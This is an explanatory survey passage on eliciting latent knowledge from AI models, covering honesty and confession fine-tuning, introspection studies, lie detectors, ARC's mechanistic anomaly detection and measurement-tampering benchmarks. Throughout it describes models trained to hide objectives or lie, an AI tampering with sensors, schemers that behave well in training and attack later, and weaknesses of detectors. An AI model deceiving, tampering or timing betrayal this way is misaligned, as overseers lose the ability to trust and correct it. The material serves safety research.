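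They tested the model on long tasks in which the system prompt gave it an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. One task was to book travel for conference visitors while choosing only American Airlines, even though it cost far more. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if the model confesses in most cases where it has a hidden objective and rarely confesses when it doesn't. The score was 0 before fine-tuning and 0.98 after it. When asked further questions, the model revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

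The most useful experiment for ELK separated the truth from the model's beliefs. Li, Phuong and Tan chose difficult questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. When they trained the model to call that answer false, it mostly stopped admitting hidden objectives in the later tests. When they trained it to call the same answer true, much of the effect returned. The fine-tuning seems to work by teaching the model to report its beliefs, which is what a truthful reporter should do. But trainers need to know what the model believes in each example, which is difficult if it believes something they don't.

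The objective was written in the prompt, so the tests measured whether the model would repeat it and required no access to hidden states. Fine-tuning also reduced how often the model followed system instructions over conflicting user instructions, from 72% to 61%, so some of the confessions may have come from disobeying the instruction to keep quiet. Li, Phuong and Tan think this contributed but was not the main cause. They also warn that results may differ for an objective acquired in training, which a model might pursue without being able to describe it.

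### A second persona

Confession training and self-report fine-tuning both change the weights that produce the model's ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) leaves those weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program can switch on and off. The model answers with the adapter off. The program then switches the adapter on and adds an instruction, and the resulting "honest persona" reviews the answer and ends with a pass or fail verdict.

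If an outside reader could have written the training reviews, the persona might just learn to imitate an outside reader. To prevent this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write each task with two system prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged misbehaviour, such as flattering the writer of an essay. The target model answered under both prompts, and Claude wrote the reviews after seeing both prompts and both sets of answers. Claude also removed cases where the target did not seem aware of its misbehaviour, or where anyone could see the problem from the answer alone. The persona therefore gets better labels than an ordinary reader could provide, but Claude still has to guess what the target was aware of.

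Dietz and colleagues tested the persona on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model exploits fictional errors in reward models, as the target in Anthropic's autoencoder test did, and other researchers had trained it to deny doing so. Half the responses in the test exploited one of these errors.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses it flagged | Clean responses it passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
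| The trained model, no persona | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| An ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Best honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Dietz and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 96% and a baseline near zero, but a model that denies everything gets 50% on the same measure, and an ordinary Llama model gets 72%. The gap between 72% and 96% is still large. Some of it might come from practice at writing reviews, because the ordinary Llama model had not received the persona's training. The written reviews are better evidence of hidden knowledge because they often named the fictional study the target had learned about, which no outside reader could have done.

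It is less clear that the persona reads what the model was computing when it answered. In the best version, the adapter is also on while the network reprocesses the conversation, so the network produces new activations. With the original activations preserved, the average fell to between 85% and 87%. Like Anthropic's verbaliser, the persona may draw partly on facts in the model's weights.

The persona also did well on kinds of misbehaviour that were missing from its training data. On a smaller model, it judged 90.6% of such cases correctly, compared with 81.0% for linear probes. The exception was invented statistics, which it detected very badly unless the researchers trained it on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false, in which case the persona would have no latent knowledge to report.

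### Asking for what a better evaluator would reward

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* deals with flawed feedback by describing the evaluator, including its flaws, in every training example, so the model can learn how the rewarded behaviour depends on who is judging it. When using the model, the developer describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. The vault's owner might train a reporter on labels from people with varying amounts of information, then ask for the answer that a fully informed evaluator would reward.

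The method's first test used political writing. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on responses from four points of view, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labelled with its slant. They then asked for "UNBIASED" responses, a label that did not appear in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed. Training on the same responses without labels gave 49.8%, and shuffling the labels gave 49.4%, so the labels' meaning mattered. However, the model had scored 82.0% before any training on the biased data, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

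In the second test, a 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting one, where *s* measured how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers varied *s* between 0.5 and 1.5 in training, stated it in the prompt, and then tested the model with *s* = 0. On average, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The 21.6% average covers six runs in which the method worked and three in which it failed.

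This second test is easier than it looks because, whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it. The training data therefore included many cases in which honesty was the best strategy. But no label in the training set shows how to respond when a vault owner describes an evaluator that nobody can fool. The reporter might report what the predictor represents, or the beliefs of a person who is only slightly harder to fool.

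### Whether models have privileged access

A model can only report what it can access. Researchers say a model has privileged access if it can report on itself using internal information that an observer could not obtain from the same outside evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this to how people can recognise their own hunger without observing their behaviour.

Some experiments support privileged access. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models predicted it better than other models with the same information did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could do this by working out what it would do. They also describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to features when making a decision. The models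 could then report these weights, which nobody could have guessed from the input. However, they may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing their own computation.

Other apparent successes have simpler explanations. One model correctly identified its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that, in later work by Song and colleagues, models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. In other research, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on the input text alone did at least as well. When they computed labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the model they tested did little better than always guessing the more common label.

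Lindsey's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) avoid this problem by changing the activations directly. He added the representation of a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything, and it sometimes did. Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on four open-weight models and added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often mistook these for changes to their activations, so they may have detected that something was unusual but not what had happened. Singh's team could not check whether this also applies to the Claude models Lindsey used.

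Singh and colleagues count a report as introspection only if the model represents something about its own representations. For ELK, it would be enough for a reporter to read the diamond's position from the predictor's state, whether or not the network represents itself as having that state. But the report does have to depend on that state, so it should do better than a classifier that sees only the input.

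A model can access the activations it produced while answering, but nobody, including Barak and colleagues, has yet tested whether it confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. Li, Phuong and Tan ran a similar test by asking their fine-tuned model about transcripts from the original GPT-4.1. The fine-tuned model detected hidden objectives slightly less well than it did with its own transcripts, and recovered noticeably fewer details. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which trains models to report low-level internal signals, suggests the opposite control, which is to train a different model to predict the same reports.

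### From reports people can check to reports they cannot

Developers can reward a report only if somebody can judge it, so all these methods assume that the model will be equally honest when nobody can. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this assumption in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They compared techniques in five settings where Claude models give dishonest answers. Two settings used a publicly available model, and three used models that researchers had fine-tuned to lie or conceal something. None of the techniques could use examples of honest or dishonest answers from these settings.

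The models answered honestly 27% of the time without intervention. The best single technique, fine-tuning on conversations in which the model answers honestly despite a prompt that encourages deception, raised the average to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated material such as code had a clearly smaller effect, so the models were not just forgetting how to lie. More elaborate methods, including adding an honesty direction to the activations, did worse.

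Wang and colleagues also trained an honest persona, which did no better than the ordinary honesty training. The persona still sometimes lied, and training it also made the model's normal persona more honest, so the two personas had not really separated. Dietz and colleagues did report better results from a persona than from simpler methods, but they counted correct verdicts on individual responses, while Wang and colleagues asked open questions. Of these questions, honesty fine-tuning did worst on those about the model's own hidden goal, with 36% honest answers.

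Researchers deliberately built most of these models to be dishonest, which makes them uncertain evidence. Cooney and his co-authors examined seven families of such models and found only limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model that has learned to call the sky green may now represent that claim as true, or may produce the sentence without representing it as false. In either case, honesty training has not failed if the model still calls the sky green.

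*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics, rather than training models to lie for the experiment. Qwen3 models, for example, often make false statements about the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly. The researchers asked 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Fine-tuning on honesty data about other subjects was one of the most reliable ways to get true answers, along with showing the model examples of truthful answers and having it continue plain text outside the usual chat format. No technique removed all the falsehoods.

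Training a model to classify lies has been less successful. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open-source models. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors were barely better than models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat them.

In the one of their settings closest to the case that matters for ELK, Wang and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions written in a cipher and to deny that it knew of any. An overseer who couldn't read the cipher couldn't tell whether the denial was true, and a reporter that imitated this overseer would say that it saw only meaningless text. After honesty training on unrelated data, and with an honesty prompt, the model revealed the instruction in roughly 80% of cases. This is encouraging because no reward in the honesty training depended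 on anyone reading the cipher. But the secret was a short English instruction that the researchers could decode to score the answers. A vault predictor's reasons for expecting a theft might have no such translation, in which case researchers couldn't score the answers.

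## Detecting unusual reasons: the theory of mechanistic anomaly detection

It might be enough for the vault's owner to know when the predictor predicts a diamond on camera for a different reason than usual, without a translation of everything the predictor has inferred. Christiano built a proposal on this idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) flags an output when the internal mechanism behind it differs from the one that produced the outputs on trusted data.

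The method starts with a trusted set, a collection of cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe. A program searches for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in these cases. When the predictor forecasts a diamond for a new plan, the program checks whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast. If it doesn't, the owner rejects the plan. People have to vouch for the trusted set, but they don't have to recognise tampering or even imagine how it might work.

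Suppose the predictor simulates physics. The diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Now a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The arrangement of atoms has changed, and the footage looks the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Christiano argues that this explanation would fail even if the fake were a perfect atomic copy. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, but the swap was a very large disturbance that the robber designed to leave everything looking the same.

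### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for things with unusual measurements. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who worked on MAD at ARC, gave the example of a factory that discards any part whose dimensions are far from the average. MAD applies the same idea to how a model handles an input. A model that has learned to add might receive larger numbers than any it has received before. If it adds them in the usual way, a good detector should not flag the input, even though the input is unusual. An ordinary input can also trigger an unusual mechanism.

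Christiano states the problem for a function *f* that measures the behaviour of interest, such as whether the predictor forecasts a diamond. If E[*f*] is the average of *f* on the trusted set and *x*\* is a new input, the task is to find how much of the difference

*f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*]

comes from the same causes that make *f* vary on the trusted set. One of his examples concerns a language model writing a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may not know the answer, or it may know the answer and represent the character as ignorant or lying. A detector that had only seen cases of the model's own ignorance should flag a case in which the character is lying, although the two stories might read the same.

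A simple approach would be to look for unusual activations. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, gives two reasons why that may not be enough. A standard outlier detector treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. The difference between a normal and an abnormal mechanism may also depend on a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them, which a linear method would miss. Neyman's alternative is to find the features that explain why the model does well on the trusted set and use only those features to predict its reward on the new input. If they predict the high reward that the model gets, it is doing well for the usual reasons; otherwise, something else is responsible.

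### Heuristic arguments

This plan needs a definition of "explanation". ARC uses heuristic arguments rather than proofs, because nobody expects to prove that a network with billions of weights will predict that diamonds stay where they are. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this assumption the presumption of independence.

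Xu's two-sensor example shows how it works. A camera reports a diamond in half of all cases, and a pressure plate under the pedestal reports the right weight in half of them. Knowing nothing else, one would expect both to report a diamond in

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

of cases. In fact, they both do so in 0.5 of cases. The missing 0.25 calls for an explanation, and there is an obvious one, which is that both sensors respond to the same diamond. The diamond is there half the time, and when it is there both sensors report it, so the revised estimate is

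0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

which matches. The presumption of independence still applies to whatever remains unexplained, such as occasional faults in each sensor. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can turn out to be wrong when someone points out another connection. Mathematicians already reason in this way. The usual argument for expecting infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) treats the primes as if they were scattered independently, and nobody has turned it into a proof.

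For a neural network, the argument might start from the averages and correlations of the inputs, use them to estimate those of the first layer's activations, and continue layer by layer. ARC calls its version of this procedure cumulant propagation. Christiano also thought that a suitable notion of explanation might come from causal scrubbing, a method that another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, developed for testing explanations.

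### The detection rule

A real predictor probably has many reasons for forecasting a diamond. A complete explanation would list them all, including tampering if it has any chance of occurring on the trusted set, but would not mark tampering as bad. ARC therefore chooses a small number *ε* that is larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons on the trusted set. A sub-explanation keeps some of the reasons and ignores the others. It counts as plausibly good if it still covers at least 1 − *ε* of the effect on the trusted set. Since the bad reasons add up to less than *ε*, the sub-explanation that keeps only the good reasons, and all of them, must be plausibly good.

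The owner doesn't know which one that is, so for each new input, the program finds the plausibly good sub-explanation that accounts for the least of the diamond's appearance. If that sub-explanation fails to explain the appearance, the program flags the input.

Suppose there are four reasons why the diamond might appear safe, with these probabilities on the trusted set:

- nobody tries to steal it (0.6)
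- the locked door keeps a thief out (0.3994)
- a guard happens to walk in on the thief (0.0005)
- someone tampers with the sensors (0.0001)

The table lists some of the possible sub-explanations and whether each one is plausibly good.

| Reasons left out | Share still covered | Plausibly good at *ε* = 0.001? | Plausibly good at *ε* = 0.0002? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering | 0.9999 | Yes | Yes |
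| The guard | 0.9995 | Yes | No |
| The guard and tampering | 0.9994 | Yes | No |
| The locked door | 0.6006 | No | No |

At *ε* = 0.001, the program can leave out the guard and still cover enough of the effect, so it flags both tampering and a plan in which the guard saves the diamond. At *ε* = 0.0002, it can leave out only tampering, so it flags only that. At *ε* = 0.00005, it could not leave out anything, and tampering would pass as normal. The owner therefore needs a value at least as large as the probability of tampering but smaller than that of the guard's arrival. If the guard's arrival were rarer than tampering, no value would separate them correctly.

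Even a very small *ε* can cause false alarms. In Christiano's example, *ε* is one in a billion, but the diamond's appearance depends on a billion equally common kinds of object permanence. The program can leave out any one of them, so it may flag an ordinary case. Christiano considers this problem manageable. Developers could make the trusted set cleaner, which would allow a smaller *ε*, or have the AI propose plans that rely on each reason about as often as it occurs on the trusted set.

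Reasons in a real network would overlap, and their probabilities would not add up. ARC hoped to apply the same rule anyway, but would need to restrict what counts as a sub-explanation. Leaving out a reason should be like removing a term from a sum. If sub-explanations could leave out any individual case, one of them could always leave out the new input while losing almost nothing else, and the rule would flag every input.

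### New threats and new defences

The rule has a more serious problem when the AI does something new and good. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases. The predictor may still model how a clever defence would stop a thief, but the diamond would then be safe for a reason that plays little part in the explanation. The program would flag the defence as suspicious, just as it would flag tampering.

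Xu proposes requiring the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason while allowing it to be in the room for any reason. If the devil demanded a game of chess for the diamond, the owner would want the AI to play and win, even though no trusted case involved chess. The owner would only care that the cameras were showing a real diamond afterwards.

To separate these two stages, ARC proposes using at least two sensors and looking for the earliest point at which their causes meet. When a defence works, the diamond is safe, and its being safe causes both the camera and the pressure plate to report it. When a robber tampers, each sensor reports a diamond because of what the robber did to that sensor. The program again looks for the sub-explanation that accounts for as little as possible of the fact that both sensors report a diamond, but now the sub-explanation has to meet two conditions:

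- On the trusted set, it covers at least 1 − *ε* of the cases in which both sensors report a diamond.
- On the new input, it explains the camera's report and the plate's report, each taken separately.

If a clever defence has saved the diamond, the sub-explanation must include the defence, because otherwise it could not explain either sensor's report. It must also include the link from a safe diamond to the agreement between the sensors, because that link accounts for nearly all the agreement on the trusted set. The defence and the link together explain why both sensors report a diamond, so the program does not flag the defence.

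If a robber has tampered with both sensors, the sub-explanation has to include the tampering's effects on the camera and on the plate. But it can leave out the tampering's contribution to the agreement between them, because that contribution was tiny on the trusted set. The agreement on the new input is then unexplained, so the program flags the input.

Xu's smallest example has five levers that each cost $1 to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth and fifth each turn on one of the two sensors. A search for the cheapest plan that turns on both sensors would tamper with them for $2 instead of building the wall for $3. With the extra conditions, the search would have to build the wall.

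Filan objected that the AI's wish to make the diamond look safe could be a common cause of both reports. Xu replied that wanting something doesn't make it happen, so an adequate explanation must include what the AI does to each sensor. He said he was unsure how this works for a system that chooses actions, and found it clearer for a predictor that only forecasts the results of actions.

The method also depends on which sensors are available. If a convincing fake of the right weight were on the pedestal, that single object would cause both reports. With only these two sensors, "an object that looks and weighs like a diamond" might fit the trusted cases as well as "a diamond" does. ARC expects the real world to provide far richer relationships than two sensors can, but in 2022 it had mostly set this part of the plan aside until it had a better definition of explanation.

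### Whether mechanisms can always be told apart

All of this assumes that an efficient test can tell one mechanism from another. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines that assumption using the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, one picks a random smaller number *a* and checks whether *aⁿ* leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail. But a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561.

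So a number can pass the test for two different reasons. Someone who used the test to search for a prime with some further property might keep finding Carmichael numbers if the property was rare among primes and common among other numbers. Better tests exist, but mathematicians had none until the 1970s, and Christiano knows of no automatic way to get from the Fermat test to one of them. Gradient descent might likewise produce a predictor that accurately forecasts the results of tampering, with no feasible way to tell that it is forecasting tampering.

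In that situation, the predictor would not know in any useful sense whether the diamond was safe, so there would be no latent knowledge to elicit. Training a truthful reporter would also fail, because gradient descent could not find one that recognised tampering, however well the loss rewarded it. The owner would have to rely on something else, such as sensors so hard to fool that protecting the diamond would be easier. Christiano had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that people don't know how to tell apart efficiently. Even so, he put the chance at only about 20% that a suitable general principle is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

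### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on these plans at ARC and left unconvinced. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives his reasons, and ARC recommended his posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its research.

**Safe distillation.** It is often unclear what should count as an anomaly, so ARC frequently worked on an easier problem that defines one clearly. Developers have a trusted model that reasons for a very long time, and they train a smarter model to give the same answers much faster. The fast model might be a schemer, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. An anomaly is any case in which the fast model's answer differs from the one the trusted model would give. The detector has to find these cases in about the time the fast model takes, without running the trusted model.

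Matolcsi accepts that this may be possible in principle, because the fast model has probably worked out the right answer even when it gives another one. But he doesn't see how the trusted model would help anyone find that answer. His example compares a neural network that plays chess very well with a program that searches every possible continuation, which would take impossibly long. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine which of the network's activations would correspond to parts of the exhaustive search. If the trusted model can also use a search engine or consult people, an explanation of why the two models agree has to include facts about the internet and those people. He concludes that most of the difficulty of the original problem remains in the easier one. When he was at ARC, most of its theoretical work assumed that a slow but reliable model of this kind was available.

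**False alarms.** Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots them down just as they lift the diamond, so that it falls back into place. Matolcsi doubts that any definition could count this as the usual reason a diamond is safe and still count tampering as unusual. ARC's other researchers agreed that a detector based only on a trusted set would sometimes raise false alarms, but they expected this to happen only in outlandish cases. Matolcsi thought that a new type of drill might be enough to cause one. He adds that the disagreement may not mean much until someone has a specific algorithm to discuss.

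By 2025, ARC's answer to false alarms relied on the fragility of tampering, an idea that Matolcsi traces back to the two-sensor proposal. If someone deletes half the actions of an AI that is honestly defending the diamond, the thief may succeed, but all the cameras will then show that the diamond is gone. If the AI is tampering with the cameras, the same deletion may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. The owner could therefore delete various parts of a plan, have the predictor forecast the footage, and reject the plan if footage from different cameras ever conflicts.

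Matolcsi thinks this idea is clever and supports experiments along these lines, but he has four doubts. One is that the idea seems to have little to do with heuristic arguments. If the plan were in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and see what the predictor would forecast. ARC hoped that a good explanation would provide a more principled way to remove parts of a plan, but nobody had worked out how.

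The number of possible deletions also grows exponentially with the number of actions. A plan with 50 actions has about a thousand trillion subsets. Matolcsi expects that an efficient search could deal with this.

Matolcsi is more worried about delegation. If the AI hires people to tamper with the cameras, deleting the action of hiring them removes all the tampering at once, so the cameras never show conflicting scenes. ARC would respond by deleting parts of the explanation instead, such as the step in which the hired people reach the second camera. But an honest defence also depends on facts like the constancy of gravity, and he has no idea whether the forecast would stay coherent without such a fact.

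His last doubt concerns a robber who tries to tamper with the cameras while the AI protects them. Deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras unprotected, so the cameras show conflicting images and the owner rejects an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

Christiano had also hoped that MAD could catch a model that behaves well in training and turns on its developers later. Matolcsi objects that such a model may act for the same reason throughout, choosing whatever will help it gain power. In training that happens to be good behaviour, and later it is an attack. The model may even have carried out small acts of sabotage in training that nobody noticed, in which case the attack would not be wholly new.

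Christiano and Xu both considered a version of this. Christiano argued that a schemer's answers on the trusted set vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. When it attacks, its answers vary because its strategy changes. Filan raised the objection to Xu using the example of an AI that is trained only up to day 40, plans to behave until day 50, and checks the date each day. Xu replied that any detailed explanation of the AI's good behaviour has to include the fact that this check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds.

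This seems a good reply to the objection that nothing in the model's mechanism changes, but it makes false alarms harder to avoid. As Xu acknowledged, a model trained only on dates before 2024 will also encounter something new on the first day of 2024. A detector that flags every value that was constant in training will flag that too.

Xu proposed dividing the problem. If new cases come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, a mechanism that never appeared among the million should be very rare, so the detector can flag every new mechanism and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million cases. People can inspect each alarm and add harmless mechanisms to the trusted list. This approach might catch a sudden betrayal as long as the world changes slowly and people can judge the flagged cases. It wouldn't be enough for the vault's owner, who needs the AI to come up with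 new defences and can't tell from the footage whether they worked.

Xu himself thought in 2023 that the most likely outcome was that the research would produce nothing.

### ARC's research in 2026

Matolcsi worried less about any of these obstacles than about the fact that nobody knew what the algorithms would look like. ARC has since moved to problems that it can state more precisely. Michael Winer, an ARC researcher giving his own views, describes the change in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which ARC had published by late May.

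The work now centres on mechanistic estimators, which take a description of a computation, such as a network's weights, and estimate something about its behaviour. Winer says ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

He illustrates the rule with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Give each number a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, then estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with a score of +1 and 480 with a score of −1. Sampling would give an estimate of

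(520 − 480) / 1,000 = 0.04

because it assumes that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. A mechanistic estimator might instead start by presuming that the scores are independent and average zero. The 1,000 results then reveal nothing about the other numbers, and the estimate is

(520 − 480) / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

This could be badly wrong if the scores are related after all. ARC thinks there would then be some reason for the relationship, which someone could give to the estimator as advice.

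If a model behaves well in a million tests, that suggests it will almost never cause a catastrophe, but a schemer that can recognise tests might behave well in all of them. ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the model's weights, without having to observe one, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture, in Winer's version, that for any type of network and any desired precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling at estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network, when the weights and inputs are random. It has launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for these networks.

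Trained networks are harder than random ones because gradient descent has put structure into their weights. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms during training and supply it to the estimator as advice. Extracting it afterwards may be impossible, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Winer says ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of how to turn structure into advice.

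Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is the only part of the plan that Winer marks as optional, and he says it is "mostly on the back burner". He thinks that if it worked, it would solve both scheming and cheating for reward. But nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. Winer can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. *MAD Agenda*, by a researcher outside ARC, aims to propose conjectures that someone could prove or refute.

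Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that its research rests on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but puts the odds that finding explanations for trained networks is feasible at less than even. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He still believes that explaining why sensors normally agree would help developers reward an AI for producing the cause of that agreement rather than just the appearance of it. ARC has done little work on this use of explanations recently because he expects the main obstacle to be finding explanations at all.

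As early as 2022, Christiano wanted experiments to begin without waiting for the theory. He recommended starting with backdoors, because a planted trigger gives a network a second mechanism and researchers can check whether a detector has found it.

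## Anomaly detectors tested on real networks

Nobody can yet fully explain a trained network's behaviour, so experimenters use a simpler statistical method. They run the network on the trusted set, record some of its internal quantities, and fit a statistical model to them. The detector flags a new input if its quantities are improbable under this model. The model doesn't identify what any activation means or which ones caused the output. The method assumes that these quantities will be unusual when a different mechanism produces the output.

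Many experiments use backdoors, as Christiano had recommended. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give the further reason that researchers can't reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. Backdoors also resemble scheming. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, describes an AI system that pays attention to whether it is in training. If it behaves differently once it can tell that training is over, the signs that training has ended work like a backdoor trigger.

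### A SmartVault made of code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from Redwood Research, is the closest experimental version of the SmartVault. It presents four datasets for testing whether a detector can tell a good outcome from measurement tampering, in which an AI manipulates several measurements to make a bad outcome look good.

In the diamond dataset, each case is a short computer program. The vault is a list that starts with a single diamond in it. A protector and a robber each take a few actions, and the program then checks the highest shine and the highest hardness among the objects in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". A language model serves as the predictor, learning to predict these three results from the code.

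All three checks can pass after a theft. In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report the vault's shine and description. The robber then takes the diamond. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. In a real positive, the checks pass and the diamond is there.

The trusted set has 5,000 programs built only from simple actions that never fool the checks. The untrusted set has 20,000, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake ones, but the detector's developer isn't told which are which. The detector's score is its AUROC for separating real positives from fake ones. A classifier trained on the trusted set alone has the usual ELK problem, because "the diamond is there" and "all the checks pass" are true of exactly the same programs in that set.

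Two of the methods that Roger and colleagues tried use the fact that there are several measurements:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering.** In 15% of the untrusted programs, some checks pass and others fail, which suggests that somebody tampered with only some of them. A probe learns to tell these programs from trusted ones, where the checks always agree. If a new program passes every check but resembles the inconsistent ones, the tampering may have succeeded. This relies on the same fragility of tampering that ARC later hoped to use.
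- **Exclusion fine-tuning.** The network learns to predict each check on every program. It also learns to predict whether all three checks pass, but only from trusted programs and from untrusted ones where at least one check failed. This second output is therefore never trained on a successful deception, and the hope is that the network will base it on the diamond. The idea comes from ARC's proposal to explain why sensors agree.

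Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. The paper is inconsistent about how they compared with a probe trained with the correct labels, since one passage says they fell well short of it and another says they almost matched it. A second dataset has stories in which an AI must make a profit and may deceive an auditor about it. Probing for evidence of tampering did best on this dataset, while exclusion fine-tuning did poorly.

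On the most realistic dataset, the detector had to recognise functions that pass every supplied test but are wrong. No method beat the simplest baselines. This may be only weak evidence against the methods, because the predictor forecast the test results poorly (AUROC 0.77). Also, a function that passes some tests and fails others probably just has a bug, so inconsistent results don't suggest tampering the way they do in the vault.

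The diamond scores leave out programs in which the diamond was safe but a check would have passed even if the diamond were gone. Roger and colleagues accept a detector that either flags or passes these programs, since both would discourage tampering. But this means the scores don't measure how often the detector would reject a plan that kept the diamond safe. The researchers also wrote the tampering actions by hand, and nothing in the experiment was trying to avoid detection.

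### Measuring distance from normal activations

The most common statistical detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average of the trusted data, taking into account how those data vary. For a list of activations *x*,

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average list of activations on the trusted set and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose there are only two activations, *a* and *b*, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is *r*. The formula becomes

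*D*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)

If *r* is 0.8, the two activations usually rise and fall together. An input with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2 gives

*D*² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 ≈ 4.4

so *D* is about 2.1. An input with *a* = 2 and *b* = −2 gives

*D*² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40

so *D* is about 6.3. Both points are equally far from the average in the ordinary sense, and both contain equally extreme values. The second gets a much higher score because it breaks the usual relationship between the activations.

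The calculation is the same for the thousands of activations in a real layer. But it has the weaknesses Neyman raised, because it takes activations only in pairs and ignores how much each one affects the output.

### Quirky models with many names

Mallen and colleagues' quirky models answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions separated her hard questions from Bob's with an average AUROC of 0.95. But EleutherAI, the research group that built the models, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score just by detecting which name was in the prompt. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so "Bob" was an unusual input regardless of how the model produced its answer.

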